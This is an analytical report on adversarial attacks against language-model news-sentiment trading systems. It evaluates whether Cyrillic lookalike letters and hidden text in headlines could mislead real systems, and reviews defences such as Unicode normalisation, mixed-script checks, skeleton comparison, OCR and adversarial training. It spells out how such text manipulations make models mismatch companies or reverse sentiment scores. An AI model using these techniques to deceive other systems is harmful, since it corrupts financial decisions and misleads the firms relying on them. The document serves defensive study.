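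Hindsight may also have influenced the choice of stocks. Rizvani and colleagues cite a list of large US firms as the source for their ten companies, and they accessed it in September 2025, five months after the backtest ended. They may have chosen the stocks earlier, but a list from that date favours companies whose shares had done well. Missing a purchase costs more in such a portfolio than in one chosen in January 2024. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in CryptoTrade, a cryptocurrency trading system. Its creators justified their choice of assets with market values from June 2024 but tested the system on data from 2023.

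### What the researchers claim

Rizvani and colleagues claim only that the attacks reduced the profit of the trading system they built. Their design supports this claim, because they compared each attacked run with an otherwise identical one. They write that real systems may behave differently and that other trading frequencies, data or models could change the outcome. The paper passed peer review at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning.

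Promptfoo's *Invisible Headline Trading Loss* (2026), an entry in a database of language-model vulnerabilities, describes the worst case as a 17.7% reduction in returns, but returns fell by 17.7 percentage points, which wiped out about 92% of the profit. The entry also notes that no independent reproduction is documented.

The researchers have shared their code, which should help others find out how they counted affected days. The missing control needs only the daily sentiment scores, so others could run it without buying the headlines if the Refinitiv licence allows the researchers to release those scores.

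## Could altered headlines reach a real trading system?

There seems to be no public report of lookalike letters or hidden text in a headline misleading a working trading system. Rizvani and colleagues altered the headlines themselves, after buying them from Refinitiv and before passing them to the model. Outside a simulation, an attack would depend on five conditions:

1. Someone with a motive can change the headline.
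2. The changed characters survive the software that collects the news.
3. The system identifies the company from the headline's text. Lookalike letters need this, but hidden text does not.
4. No other report makes up for the error.
5. The attacker gains something.

There is good evidence that common collection software keeps altered characters, but little evidence that anyone would profit from them.

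### Who could change a headline?

Rizvani and colleagues describe three ways an altered headline could reach a trading system. The writer could alter it at the source, someone could intercept and change it on its way to the system, or someone could change it inside a news vendor. They consider the last very unlikely. They give no example of anyone using lookalike letters or hidden text in these ways, but people have put ordinary false news into channels that traders trusted.

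In August 2000, Mark Jakob, a former employee of the press-release service Internet Wire, sent it a fake announcement that the chief executive of Emulex, a maker of networking equipment, had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. Internet Wire distributed the announcement, news services repeated it, and Emulex's shares lost more than half their value before Nasdaq halted trading.

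On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. Xie and colleagues, citing a Washington Post article, report that the market lost $136 billion in value within 60 seconds. Prices recovered within minutes, so only people who sold before the recovery lost money for good. The hoax shows that false news in a trusted channel can move prices, but it did not involve a character trick, and anyone could read the false claim.

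On social media, an attacker doesn't need to break in. The attacker in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* only has to post a quote tweet. However, in IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, the researchers caution that the models they attacked came from academics and that traders probably don't use them directly, though they thought similar models in use might share the weakness.

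The attack in *Fake News, Real Crashes* also needs only a public post. Across more than 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 stocks, fabricated news had an average success rate of 62%, compared with 14% for what the paper calls control-plane payloads, apparently attempts to take over the agent's instructions. The researchers did not post on a live platform or attack a working system. If the result holds outside the simulator, an attacker who can post freely has little need for lookalike letters, which would mainly suit someone who can alter genuine news and wants nobody to notice.

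The backtest also gave the attacker more reach than an author would have. The researchers altered every headline about the chosen stock on the day of the attack, whereas an author controls only their own. On 1 August 2024, the system matched eight headlines to Nvidia. The published scores allow a comparison between altering all eight and altering only the most positive one:

| Attack on 1 August 2024 | Fall in weekly average, all eight altered | Fall in weekly average, one altered |
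|---|---|---|
| Lookalike letters | 0.064 | 0.009 |
| Hidden text | 0.198 | 0.032 |

The first row counts a day without headlines as zero. Someone who controlled only one headline would have had about a sixth or a seventh of the effect. This limit matters less on quiet days, when a stock may have only one headline, but large price moves usually attract more coverage.

### What collection software keeps

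A firm that gathers its own news often uses a free software library to extract text from web pages. Rizvani and colleagues tested four such libraries with their default settings in mid-2025 and examined two trading platforms, QuantConnect and OpenBB.

| Software and version | Hidden text | Lookalike letters |
|---|---|---|
| Scrapy 2.13.3 | Keeps it | Keeps them |
| BeautifulSoup 4.13.5 | Keeps it | Keeps them |
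| Cheerio 1.1.2 | Keeps it | Keeps them |
| newspaper3k 0.2.8 | Removes some | Keeps them |
| QuantConnect Lean 2.5 | No filter | No check, though it changes some punctuation |
| OpenBB 4.4.5 | No filter | No check |

None of the four libraries normalises Unicode by default, which would convert different encodings of similar text to one standard form. Rizvani and colleagues blame developers who use the libraries on untrusted pages without adding a filter, rather than the libraries themselves, whose purpose is to return what a page contains. The tests show that the default settings offer little protection, but they don't show how many firms add their own.

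Rizvani and colleagues call QuantConnect, OpenBB and the backtesting program Backtrader vulnerable because these platforms do little to clean scraped web pages. "Vulnerable" here means that a platform would probably not remove the characters, not that anyone has sent an altered headline through it. The description fits OpenBB, which scrapes news, but Backtrader only passes on the text its user supplies. QuantConnect gets news from the vendor Tiingo, which combines more than 120 providers, according to QuantConnect's *Tiingo News Feed*. An altered headline would have to get through Tiingo's processing first, and the paper reports no test of that.

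The search-engine attacks mentioned earlier suggest that altered characters can remain in the text that large commercial systems collect. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *How to Spread Disinformation with Unicode*, the targets included Bing's GPT-4-powered chatbot. But search companies have different priorities from financial news vendors, so this is only indirect evidence about trading systems.

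Rizvani and colleagues told the trading platforms' maintainers about the problem in September 2025. Their paper, submitted in January 2026, mentions no reply, and the maintainers do not seem to have responded publicly. The checks cover only the listed versions, so later releases may behave differently.

### Who prepares the news?

The tests of web-scraping software matter most for firms that collect their own news. To find out what firms do, Rizvani and colleagues invited 83 finance practitioners to complete an online questionnaire between 10 and 23 September 2025 and received 27 valid responses. Twelve respondents worked in asset management and eight at hedge funds. Fourteen were quantitative researchers.

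Sixteen respondents (59%) said data vendors such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare the news for their analytics or trading models. Ten chose an in-house team and eight chose shared responsibility. Respondents could give more than one answer. Nineteen described AI as at least somewhat common in their industry for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading, but only nine said they used AI to score news sentiment or planned to.

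The survey also asked how realistic it was that manipulated or malicious news could mislead an AI system and cause a wrong trade. Nine respondents (33%) chose "very realistic" and 15 (55.6%) "somewhat realistic". Two chose "not realistic" and one was unsure.

Those answers offer only weak support for the attacks in the study. The question covered all manipulated news and did not mention lookalike letters or hidden text, so a respondent could have been thinking of the Associated Press hoax. The question also asked for an opinion, not for experience of an incident.

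The sample is also small. Even if the 27 respondents had been a random sample of practitioners, the 95% confidence interval for the "very realistic" share would run from about 19% to 52%. The sample was not random. The researchers approached people they found through public sources and social networks such as LinkedIn, and two-thirds of those invited did not take part. People already worried about the subject may have been more willing to answer. Rizvani and colleagues avoid drawing general conclusions from the survey, although they write in their abstract that it confirms their hypotheses.

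If the answer about vendors is roughly right, the more important question is what happens to altered text inside a vendor's feed. Rizvani and colleagues don't know whether vendors clean headlines, but public documents partly answer this.

Refinitiv's *Real-Time News* (2020), a guide for developers who use the feed, specifies UTF-8 text, which can represent both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so the format allows lookalike letters. Hidden text is less likely to work because the feed delivers story bodies as plain text, and the guide's sample headline is also plain text. Plain text contains no display instructions, so a person reading the story would see the added phrase.

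LSEG, which now owns Refinitiv, advertises in its 2026 brochure *Human generated. Machine readable* that it normalises the news. The brochure doesn't specify whether this covers lookalike letters. In the description of the news archive, the word refers to consistent company symbols and data fields, so normalising may not involve changing letters at all.

### Company codes that bypass the headline

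Vendors often send company codes with a story. Refinitiv attaches a Reuters Instrument Code, such as "IBM.N" for IBM, and usually a number that identifies the company rather than a particular listing. A program can read these codes without interpreting the headline. If someone replaces a letter in the company's name, the code stays the same.

Some headlines contain the company's Reuters code. The guide's example, an announcement from the Indian company Firstsource Solutions, ends with the code in angle brackets. If an attacker altered only the company's name, the code would still identify the company.

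Other vendors offer similar codes:

- **Bloomberg:** In a statement published by InPublishing, a Bloomberg executive describes automated tagging, with human oversight, that links news directly to tradable securities. The TRADE's *Bloomberg enhances real-time news feeds offerings with customisable capabilities* calls these feeds "tickerised".
- **Dow Jones:** Acuity Trading's *Dow Jones News API Documentation* lists companies among the identifiers that Dow Jones adds to its articles.
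- **MT Newswires:** A product description from Nasdaq advertises ticker-tagged news in more than 130 categories.
- **LSEG:** LSEG's *Headlines Direct* describes a fast, headline-only feed for trading on events, which also carries tags.

Rizvani and colleagues still had a reason to match companies by name. A story's codes can cover every company in it, but sentiment scoring depends on which company the headline is about. Their search for Microsoft, for example, returned a headline about Nvidia.

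Codes can still narrow the choice. If a story has only Nvidia's code, the system can match it to Nvidia even if the name in the headline contains a strange letter. If it has two codes, the system can choose between two companies instead of ten. The researchers' system had a similar clue, because each headline came from a search for a particular company. It could have flagged any headline that came up in a search for Nvidia but that the model failed to match. The 99.1% failure rate for lookalike letters is therefore a poor guide to how a system that uses such clues would perform.

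The protection depends on how the vendor assigns the codes. Tiingo's *Financial News API for Stocks, ETFs, FX, and Cryptocurrencies* says Tiingo tags stories by mentions of companies and products, including slang, rather than relying on tickers. An altered name might mislead that tagger too. QuantConnect's *About Tiingo News Feed* describes the archive as one file per ticker, so a story that Tiingo failed to tag might never reach the right file. There seems to be no published test of either possibility.

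A tagger that reads the whole story is more likely to identify the company than one that reads only the headline, because the attacker in the study cannot change the article's text, which probably repeats the company's name in ordinary letters. Human checks may not help much, since a person would see a normal name and would add the missing code only if they noticed its absence.

Not every customer receives the codes, either. A vendor's simpler search function may return only the headline, time, source and story number. A firm that scrapes public pages has to do its own matching. Codes also don't protect against hidden bad news, which changes the sentiment score of a correctly matched headline.

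### Would another report make up for the error?

Important news rarely arrives as a single headline. According to Refinitiv's guide, Reuters usually starts with an alert, which consists only of a headline. A short article follows 5 to 20 minutes later, often with a different headline, and a longer update may come 20 to 30 minutes after that. A trading system that decides once a day could read all of them, so losing the alert would have little effect unless the attacker could also alter the later versions.

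A system that trades within seconds of an alert doesn't have this protection, because no later version exists yet. LSEG sells Headlines Direct for this kind of trading.

Refinitiv suggests that customers who want only the newest copy of a story should let later versions replace earlier ones. An ordinary update would then remove an altered headline even if nobody had noticed the alteration, but an altered update could also replace a good headline.

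Reuters also has formal procedures for refiling stories with minor errors, issuing corrections and withdrawing stories. Its feed marks corrections and deletions so that programs can act on them. But someone has to notice the error first. A misspelt name might prompt a correction, but an altered name that looks identical to the original probably wouldn't.

News outlets sometimes repeat each other's reports, so a second outlet isn't always an independent check. In April 2025, false posts on X claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. Market Realist's *Turns out, an AI-generated fake news has the power…* (2026) recounts the episode, relying partly on an analysis by CNN. The first post appeared at 10:11 a.m., and share prices surged within minutes. CNBC then showed the claim on screen, and Reuters repeated it, citing CNBC. Prices fell back after the White House denied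 the story, and both outlets reported the denial.

A firm that required two sources might have accepted this false claim, because the second source was repeating the first. Copying can also spread altered characters, since a site that copies a headline containing a Cyrillic letter usually copies the letter too. A journalist who types a new headline unknowingly removes it.

The tariff story also differed from an altered headline in that its claim was visible, so the White House could deny it. Nobody would issue a denial for an altered headline that looked correct.

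### What would the attacker gain?

The attack in the study costs the investor money, but none of it goes to the attacker. Most people who spread false financial news have a clearer motive. A University of Colorado Boulder article (2025) lists several motives, including profits from short-term trades, advertising income from clicks, ideology and the enjoyment of trolling investors. In its example, people bet against Farmland Partners' shares and then published a false report about the company. Jakob had also bet against Emulex, and his trades earned him about $240,000, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

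Both schemes depended on a fall in the price, which required many investors to believe the false news. An altered headline misleads only machines, and perhaps only those that use similar models. Suppose it stops one system from buying, say, $100,000 of Nvidia shares. Investors trade billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares on a normal day, so the missing order would not noticeably move the price, and someone betting against Nvidia would gain nothing from it.

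The attack could be profitable if many trading systems made the same mistake, particularly about a company whose shares trade less often. This could happen if the systems relied on the same vendor. LSEG, for example, sells sentiment scores for 40,000 companies, so an error in one score could reach many customers at once. But the attack would have to mislead LSEG's own models, which Rizvani and colleagues did not test.

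A competitor or a vandal might be satisfied with harming one firm, but would have trouble finding out whether the attack had worked, because the firm's orders are private. The attack might even have helped the firm, as some attacks did in the backtest.

### How might EU and US law apply?

The main EU and US rules could cover an altered headline, but no court seems to have applied them to text that misleads only machines.

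Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation (2014) defines market manipulation to include spreading information, including over the internet, that gives or is likely to give false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument. This applies only if the person spreading the information knew, or ought to have known, that it was false or misleading. Hidden text about invented losses fits this definition fairly well.

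Lookalike letters fit less well, because the visible headline remains true and the software misses a true signal rather than receiving a false one. Article 12 also covers other deceptive behaviour that affects, or is likely to affect, a price, even without a false statement. But one small system's missed purchase of Nvidia might have too little effect on the price to qualify. Article 15 also prohibits attempted manipulation, so a failed attack could still be illegal if the attacker was trying to move the market.

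In the United States, Rule 10b-5 under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits schemes to defraud, untrue statements about important facts, and conduct that deceives "any person", in connection with buying or selling securities. The rule does not separately require the price to move. A defendant could argue that a program is not a person, but the SEC could reply that the attacker deceived the firm that relied on the program.

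A firm that the attack kept from buying a stock might be unable to claim damages under the rule. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), the Supreme Court limited private claims to people who had bought or sold securities. The SEC is not bound by that limit and could bring its own case.

US law also requires proof of intent or something close to it, so an honest mistake would not be securities fraud. Rizvani and colleagues expect that someone accused of publishing an altered headline could claim it was a mistake. They quote Refinitiv's terms of service, which do not guarantee error-free news. Such terms may protect a vendor from a customer's claim over an accidental error, but they would not excuse someone who deliberately changed a headline. The excuse of a mistake would be more believable for hidden words, which might be left over from a web page's template, than for a single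 Cyrillic letter inside an English company name, which is hard to type by accident.

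## How well does cleaning the text work?

Cleaning can undo most lookalike letters and invisible characters before a model reads the headline. It cannot correct misleading wording, and some methods damage harmless text. A sensible order is:

1. Extract only the text that a person would see on the page.
2. Remove or flag invisible characters and display controls.
3. Normalise the text, so that different encodings of the same character become identical.
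4. Look for words that mix alphabets.
5. Compare the words with a list of company names.

The order of the cleaning steps matters because some steps destroy information that others need. For example, stripping the markup from a page also removes the only evidence that a phrase was hidden. Rizvani and colleagues recommend that news vendors store each headline's raw code and a copy of how it looks on screen, so that someone can check for hidden text later.

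### Keeping only what a reader sees

The browser function innerText returns a page's text roughly as displayed, leaving out passages that the page's code marks as not to be displayed. But as Rizvani and colleagues point out, it still returns text that is too small to see or almost the same colour as the background. A stricter program could calculate each passage's size, colour and position and drop whatever nobody could read. It would need a cut-off between faint and invisible, and any cut-off would miss some hidden text or remove some genuine text, such as a pale grey caption.

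Headlines rarely need markup, so a system could use a simpler rule and set aside any headline that contains some. This would wrongly flag headlines with links or italic titles. It would also fail if a vendor had already converted the page to plain text, because the hidden phrase would then be a few ordinary words in ordinary letters, and none of the later steps could detect it. Rizvani and colleagues discuss these difficulties but report no test of a filter for hidden text.

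### Invisible characters and display controls

Deleting a zero-width character from inside "Tesla" restores the name exactly. Deletion works less well for the other two kinds of control that Boucher and colleagues used. Deleting a reordering control leaves the letters in their stored order, which may not be the order the reader saw. If a backspace is deleted, the letter it had hidden stays in the text. English headlines need neither control, so flagging a headline that contains one is safer than repairing it.

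Deleting an invisible character can also change the meaning of a text. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives a Persian example in which removing one changes "a letter" into "names of". Deletion can break up an emoji too. Di Cristofaro shows that the face with spiral eyes consists of a face with crossed-out eyes, a joiner and a dizziness symbol. Without the joiner, a sentiment model would receive two emojis the author didn't choose. Deleting these characters is therefore safe for English headlines but not for every feed.

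### The four normalisation forms

Unicode often has more than one way to store the same text. The "é" in "Nestlé" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two versions should look identical, and the Unicode Consortium calls them canonically equivalent. It also defines a looser relation, compatibility equivalence, between characters that have the same basic meaning but may look different, such as a superscript 5 and an ordinary 5.

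The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms. In their names, D stands for decomposed, C for composed and K for compatibility. The table shows what each form does to three examples, including the single character that some fonts use for a joined "fi".

| Form | "é" | Joined "fi" | Cyrillic "а" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | "e" + accent | Unchanged | Unchanged |
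| NFC | One character | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| NFKD | "e" + accent | "f" + "i" | Unchanged |
| NFKC | One character | "f" + "i" | Unchanged |

To convert text to NFKC, a program first splits each character into simpler ones, using a table of canonical and compatibility equivalents. It then puts any accents into a standard order and recombines letters with their accents where a single character exists. The Cyrillic "а" has no entry in that table because Unicode treats it as a separate letter from the Latin "a", so every Unicode normalization form leaves it unchanged. A form that merged the two would also put Latin letters into ordinary Russian text.

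NFKC still helps with company matching. It turns a no-break space, which web pages often use to keep two words on one line, into an ordinary space, so an exact search for "Eli Lilly" can find the name. It also converts Unicode's bold and sans-serif mathematical letters, which some people use to decorate social media posts, into ordinary ones.

The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text. NFKC changes "¼" into a 1, a slash and a 4, so an interest rate of 2¼% in a headline becomes 21/4%, which a model could easily misread. A system can avoid this by sending the NFC version to the sentiment model and using NFKC only to look for company names. This agrees with the Consortium's general advice, which suggests NFKC and NFKD for loose matching.

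### Detecting mixed alphabets

Unicode Technical Standard 39 (current version August 2026) describes how to detect text that mixes scripts, meaning alphabets and other writing systems. A program looks up the scripts in which each character is used, and if the characters have no script in common, the text is mixed. Digits and most punctuation count as belonging to every script, so "Q3" isn't flagged as mixed.

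The check flags "Tesla" with a Cyrillic last letter because the five letters don't all belong to one script. It would also flag every altered company name that Rizvani and colleagues list, because each contains at least one word that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters.

The altered ticker for ExxonMobil, XOM, is entirely Cyrillic because all three letters have Cyrillic lookalikes. A check for mixed scripts finds nothing wrong with the ticker alone, but it flags the full headline because the rest is in Latin letters.

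Checking a full headline for mixed alphabets produces more false alarms than checking each word separately, because an English headline may quote a Russian word. Single words can also cause false alarms. A report on one of Eli Lilly's Alzheimer's drugs might use a Greek letter in "β-amyloid", and the Unicode Consortium gives "Toys-Я-Us" as an example of a mixed name. A stricter rule that allowed only the basic characters of an English keyboard would reject "Nestlé" and the euro sign.

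The check also misses some substitutions. One of the Consortium's examples, "Circle" with the digit 1 in place of the "l", passes because digits belong to every script. A version in mathematical letters also passes, although NFKC would turn those into ordinary ones. When the check does flag a word, it doesn't identify the company.

### Comparing skeletons

To find out whether two names look alike, Standard 39 converts each into a "skeleton" and compares the results. The conversion replaces each character with its prototype, a character that stands for a whole group of lookalikes. In full, the steps are:

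1. Arrange the characters in the order in which a screen would display them on a left-to-right line.
2. Put each accent after its letter, and replace symbols that right-to-left text displays in mirror image, such as "<".
3. Convert the text to NFD.
4. Remove characters that normally have no visible shape.
5. Replace each remaining character with its prototype. A character without an entry in the data file stays as it is.
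6. Convert the text to NFD again.

The standard allows programs to skip the first two steps if the text contains no letters from right-to-left scripts such as Hebrew or Arabic. Skipping them is risky for untrusted headlines, because a reordering control can reverse Latin letters too. The program should check for these controls first.

As an example, suppose someone has replaced the last letter of "Tesla" with the Cyrillic "а" and put an invisible character after the "T".

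| After step | Ordinary name | Altered name |
|---|---|---|
| Start | T, e, s, l, a | T, invisible character, e, s, l, Cyrillic а |
| 1 to 3 | T, e, s, l, a | T, invisible character, e, s, l, Cyrillic а |
| 4 | T, e, s, l, a | T, e, s, l, Cyrillic а |
| 5 | T, e, s, l, a | T, e, s, l, a |
| 6 | T, e, s, l, a | T, e, s, l, a |

Step 5 succeeds because the data file maps the Cyrillic letter to the Latin one. This makes the skeletons the same, so the program can match the altered word to Tesla. The file contains about 6,565 such mappings, according to the blogger paultendo in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

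The program must also convert its own list of names. The standard maps the digit 1 to the letter "l", so the skeleton of "1-800-Flowers" begins with "l" and would not match the ordinary spelling. If the program applies NFKC first, it must do so to both the headline and the list, because NFKC and the data file give different results for some characters (31, according to the title of paultendo's post). It should also make the skeleton before it changes capitals to lowercase, because some capitals that look alike have different lowercase forms.

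Some skeletons match when they should not. The standard groups two characters together if each resembles a third, even if they don't look much like each other. The Unicode Consortium accepts that the test is sometimes too inclusive, because measuring how similar two characters are would take much more computation. False matches are unlikely among ten well-known companies, but a system that follows thousands should check its list for names with the same skeleton.

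### Why the model should not read the skeleton

Converting the whole headline into a skeleton before giving it to the language model also changes text that nobody has tampered with. The "13%" in the Nvidia headline would become "l3%", with a lowercase L instead of the digit 1. The French letter "œ" becomes "oe", and the "é" in "Nestlé" becomes an "e" followed by a separate accent, which may give the model different tokens.

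The Unicode Consortium says that the mappings should "definitely not be used" to normalise identifiers such as user names. Prototypes can come from different scripts, so a skeleton may mix scripts and be unfit to display. Prototypes can also change between versions of Unicode, so a firm that stores skeletons must recalculate them after an update. The normalisation forms do not have this problem, because the Consortium guarantees that existing characters will give the same result in later versions.

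A better design uses the skeleton only to find the company's name. If a word's skeleton matches Tesla's, the program replaces that word with "Tesla" in Latin letters and leaves the rest of the headline unchanged. It could repair altered tone words the same way, by checking any word that mixes alphabets against an English dictionary.

The table shows why a system needs several checks. The last column assumes that the program compares skeletons after applying NFKC.

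| Change to the company's name | NFKC alone | Mixed-alphabet check of the word | Skeleton comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Cyrillic letter | No effect | Flags it | Finds the company |
| All letters Cyrillic | No effect | Misses it | Finds the company if every letter is in the data file |
| Mathematical letters | Restores the name | Misses it | Finds the company |
| Digit 1 for "l" | No effect | Misses it | Finds the company |
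| Zero-width space | No effect | Misses it | Finds the company |
| Ordinary misspelling | No effect | Misses it | Usually fails |

### The filter in the study

Rizvani and colleagues wrote a simpler filter that runs just before company matching. It looks for the Cyrillic letters they used in the attack and changes them back. It undid every substitution they tested and took less than 0.1 seconds per headline on an ordinary computer.

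Cleaning is fast enough for a system that trades once a day. Even at the full 0.1 seconds each, the nine Nvidia headlines would take under a second. Quoniam's 1.5 million articles a day would take one computer about 42 hours, so a firm of that size would have to divide the work among several computers or use a faster program.

The perfect result shows only that the filter can reverse a known list. Rizvani and colleagues both chose the substitutions and wrote the filter, and their list has just 30 pairs of letters. They acknowledge that a Greek lookalike, or a Cyrillic letter outside the list, would get past the filter. The list also gives the same Cyrillic letter as the substitute for both "Y" and "Z", although it resembles only "Y". A filter that reversed the list mechanically might therefore restore Eli Lilly's ticker, LLY, incorrectly. Since the researchers report no failures, the entry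 for "Z" is probably a misprint.

Restoring the letters also doesn't make company matching perfect, because the system failed to match some unaltered headlines too.

### When a suspicious character is harmless

Extending the list creates new errors. Rizvani and colleagues give the example of an attacker who replaces the "l" in "Google" with a vertical bar, "|". A filter could change every bar back into an "l", but they found a genuine Refinitiv headline that uses a bar to separate "J.P. Morgan" from "Software", and the filter would turn that bar into a stray "l".

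In that headline, the damage is small. Changing every 1 into an "l" would do more harm, because financial headlines are full of numbers. A narrower rule could replace a bar only when it has letters on both sides, but it would garble headlines from a publisher that separates phrases with bars and no spaces. A skeleton comparison avoids the problem because it never changes the text the model reads. A bar on its own matches no company name, so the program leaves it in place.

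Even a rule that rejects every accent and non-Latin letter lets the bar through, because the bar is an ordinary keyboard character.

### Reading a picture of the headline

Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns a picture of text into characters. A trading system could display a headline as a browser would, take a picture of it and run OCR on the picture. The picture contains no code points, so OCR set to English would normally return a Latin "a" for a Cyrillic "а" that looks exactly like it. Text that the browser does not draw is absent from the picture, and reordered letters appear in the order that a person sees.

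Rizvani and colleagues mention OCR as another possible way to clean headlines, but they caution that it is not very reliable. They cite *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2025), which concerns text attacks on OCR and on vision transformers, a type of model that processes images. OCR relies on small details of a letter's shape instead of its code point, so a change that a person overlooks may still cause it to misread the letter. It can also misread unaltered text, a serious drawback when one wrong digit changes the size of a profit.

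OCR may be more useful as a check on the stored text than as a replacement for it. The Nvidia headline has 11 words. Adding the study's three-word hidden phrase brings the stored text to 14 words, but the picture still shows 11. OCR may misread a letter, but it rarely drops three words from a clear headline, so a difference of that size is good evidence of hidden text. Lookalike letters are harder to detect this way, because a single differing character could also be an OCR error. The comparison also requires the original page code, because if a vendor delivers the hidden phrase as plain text, the phrase will appear in the picture too.

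### Asking a language model to restore the text

*The Lies Characters Tell* (Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu, 2025) uses large language models to normalise text altered with unusual Unicode characters. A model can use the surrounding words to work out the intended characters, so it may recover a name even when no list of lookalikes contains the substitution.

The ten models that Rizvani and colleagues compared differed widely in how well they could identify the company in an altered headline. The researchers asked the models only to name a company and did not warn them about strange characters, so directly asking a model to restore the text could work better. They suggest prompting models to examine their input critically, but they did not test this.

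A model that rewrites a headline may also change more than it should, for example by correcting the grammar, rounding a number or replacing an unfamiliar company with a famous one. Hidden bad news would probably survive the rewrite, because it is written in normal letters that don't need to be restored.

Comparing skeletons can check the model's work. If the restored headline has the same skeleton as the original, the model has changed only lookalikes and invisible characters. The system can therefore accept a Latin "a" in place of a Cyrillic "а" and reject a change from "13%" to "30%". The test would accept an "l" in place of a 1, because both have the same prototype. It would reject a correct restoration if the substitute was missing from the data file, which is where a language model would help most. Those cases would need a person or some other check.

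### Spelling correction

None of these methods repairs an ordinary misspelling. A spelling corrector compares an unknown word with a dictionary and chooses a similar word, usually a common one that needs few changes. There seems to be no published test of spelling correction as a defence for a trading system, and there are good reasons to test it first.

Company names often look like misspellings. "Lyft" is one letter away from "lift", so a corrector with a general dictionary could remove the company from its own headline. Adding company names to the dictionary prevents this, but the corrector may then choose the wrong company. "Vista" is one letter away from both Visa and Vistra, a power company, but it could also correctly refer to Vista Energy, a listed oil producer. A wrong correction would attribute one company's news to another, which can be worse than losing the headline. Misspelled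 tone words can also be ambiguous, as "fals" could mean "falls" or "false".

Even a corrector that rarely damages correct names can spoil more headlines than it fixes, because altered headlines are probably rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 10,000 headlines contain a deliberately misspelt company name. A corrector that repaired 9 of them but damaged the name in 1% of the others would spoil about 100 headlines. A useful test would therefore include many unaltered headlines, especially about companies with unusual or similar names, and count the names the corrector damages as well as those it repairs.

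## Can the sentiment model itself be made robust?

Some altered text will get past any filter, so the model's handling of that text also matters. Rizvani and colleagues compared ten models and found wide differences. With lookalike letters in the company's name, O3 still matched 88.4% of headlines, while FinBERT matched 0.9%. Knowing why would help a firm choose a model or train a better one, but the published results don't establish the cause.

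### Why did O3 do better than O3 Pro?

Rizvani and colleagues credit O3's good results to its reasoning, but O3 Pro, which OpenAI offers as a version of O3 that reasons for longer, matched only 46.4%. The paper also includes no record of O3's reasoning. For the matching task, the researchers told every model to return only headline numbers and tickers, without explanations, so they probably inferred from O3's good results that reasoning helped.

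The tokenizer is an unlikely explanation too. OpenAI's public tokenizer library, tiktoken, lists the same vocabulary for 4o, O3 and GPT-5, yet O3 matched far more of the altered headlines than the other two.

The researchers limited each reply from OpenAI's models to 2,048 tokens, which may have hurt O3 Pro. If that limit included the reasoning, a model that reasoned at length about strange letters could have run out of tokens before it named a company. But the limit can't account for all of O3 Pro's errors, because hidden text also reversed more than twice as many of its scores as of O3's, and a reversed score is a complete answer.

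Two closely related models had scores 42 percentage points apart, so these 2025 results are a poor guide to newer models. A firm would have to test the exact version it uses and repeat the test after each update.

### Do the more profitable models have to be weaker?

FinLLaMA earned more than O3 on unaltered news but was far more vulnerable to lookalike letters. Rizvani and colleagues conclude from such differences that firms face a trade-off between everyday profit and the risk of an attack.

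Someone choosing between O3 and FinLLaMA faces a real trade-off, but the other results don't suggest that robustness lowers returns. Among the seven general-purpose models, O3 had both the highest return and the highest accuracy under attack, while Gemini Pro 1.5 had the lowest of both. The apparent trade-off comes from the three finance models, which are probably much smaller than O3. Their size or narrower training may explain their weakness under attack. A firm could use one model for matching and another for sentiment, which might combine O3's resistance to lookalike letters with FinLLaMA's profits, but the study reports no such combination.

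Training on financial text doesn't seem to protect a model in general. The table shows the range of attack success rates that Liu and colleagues reported across three datasets. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, while GCG, an attack from 2023, adds text, as ChameleonAttack does.

| Model | TextFooler | GCG | ChameleonAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 12.3% to 15.2% | 58.1% to 61.4% | 84.5% to 86.7% |
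| BERT | 9.1% to 12.3% | 68.1% to 71.6% | 88.2% to 90.5% |
| FinBERT | 6.1% to 8.7% | 73.2% to 76.3% | 91.3% to 93.4% |

FinBERT was the most robust of the three against synonyms and the least robust against added text. If the oddly low TextFooler results are right, no single robustness score can rank these models. Leippold and Turetken, whose paraphrases caused errors in both FinBERT and FinGPT, also call for more robust financial models.

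### Training on altered text

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes adversarial training as a standard way to make language models more robust. For a sentiment model, it works as follows:

1. Attack the current model with altered versions of labelled headlines.
2. Add the successful alterations to the training data, with the original labels.
3. Train the model on the original and altered headlines together.
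4. Attack the new model and repeat, because it may have new weaknesses.

FinBERT is small enough that the extra computing is manageable. Running the model on a 20-word sentence, then again with each word removed in turn, takes 21 runs, so finding the influential words in all 4,840 sentences of the Financial PhraseBank would take about 100,000 runs. At the 400 articles a second that Johnsen and Shasharina report for FinBERT, each round would take about four minutes.

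The method can only teach distinctions that the tokens preserve. If a tokenizer turns the altered forms of "Tesla" and "Nvidia" into the same unknown token, training cannot teach the model to tell them apart. If the altered names break into different fragments, the model can learn which fragments belong to which company. It may still fail on names altered with Greek letters if the training used only Cyrillic ones.

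Adversarial training is also the wrong remedy for hidden bad news that reaches the model as plain text. Training on the altered headlines would teach the model that a sentence mentioning losses and layoffs can be positive, so it might start to ignore genuine reports of them.

A simpler method adds random typing errors to the training text, without searching for the most harmful ones. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) explains that the kind of error matters because dropping a word removes only that word's tokens, while changing one character can make the tokenizer split the whole word differently. In tests of eight models that convert sentences into vectors, performance initially declined at different rates as errors increased, but after brief further training all eight followed nearly the same curve. The paper concludes that the training objective matters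 more than the architecture, and that a developer can train a model to resist a chosen kind of error. A developer worried about altered company names would therefore train with changed characters rather than missing words.

More of the training errors should also be in company names, because an attacker would change the name every time. Only 6 of the 46 letters in the Nvidia headline belong to the company's name, so changing one letter at random would alter the name about 13% of the time.

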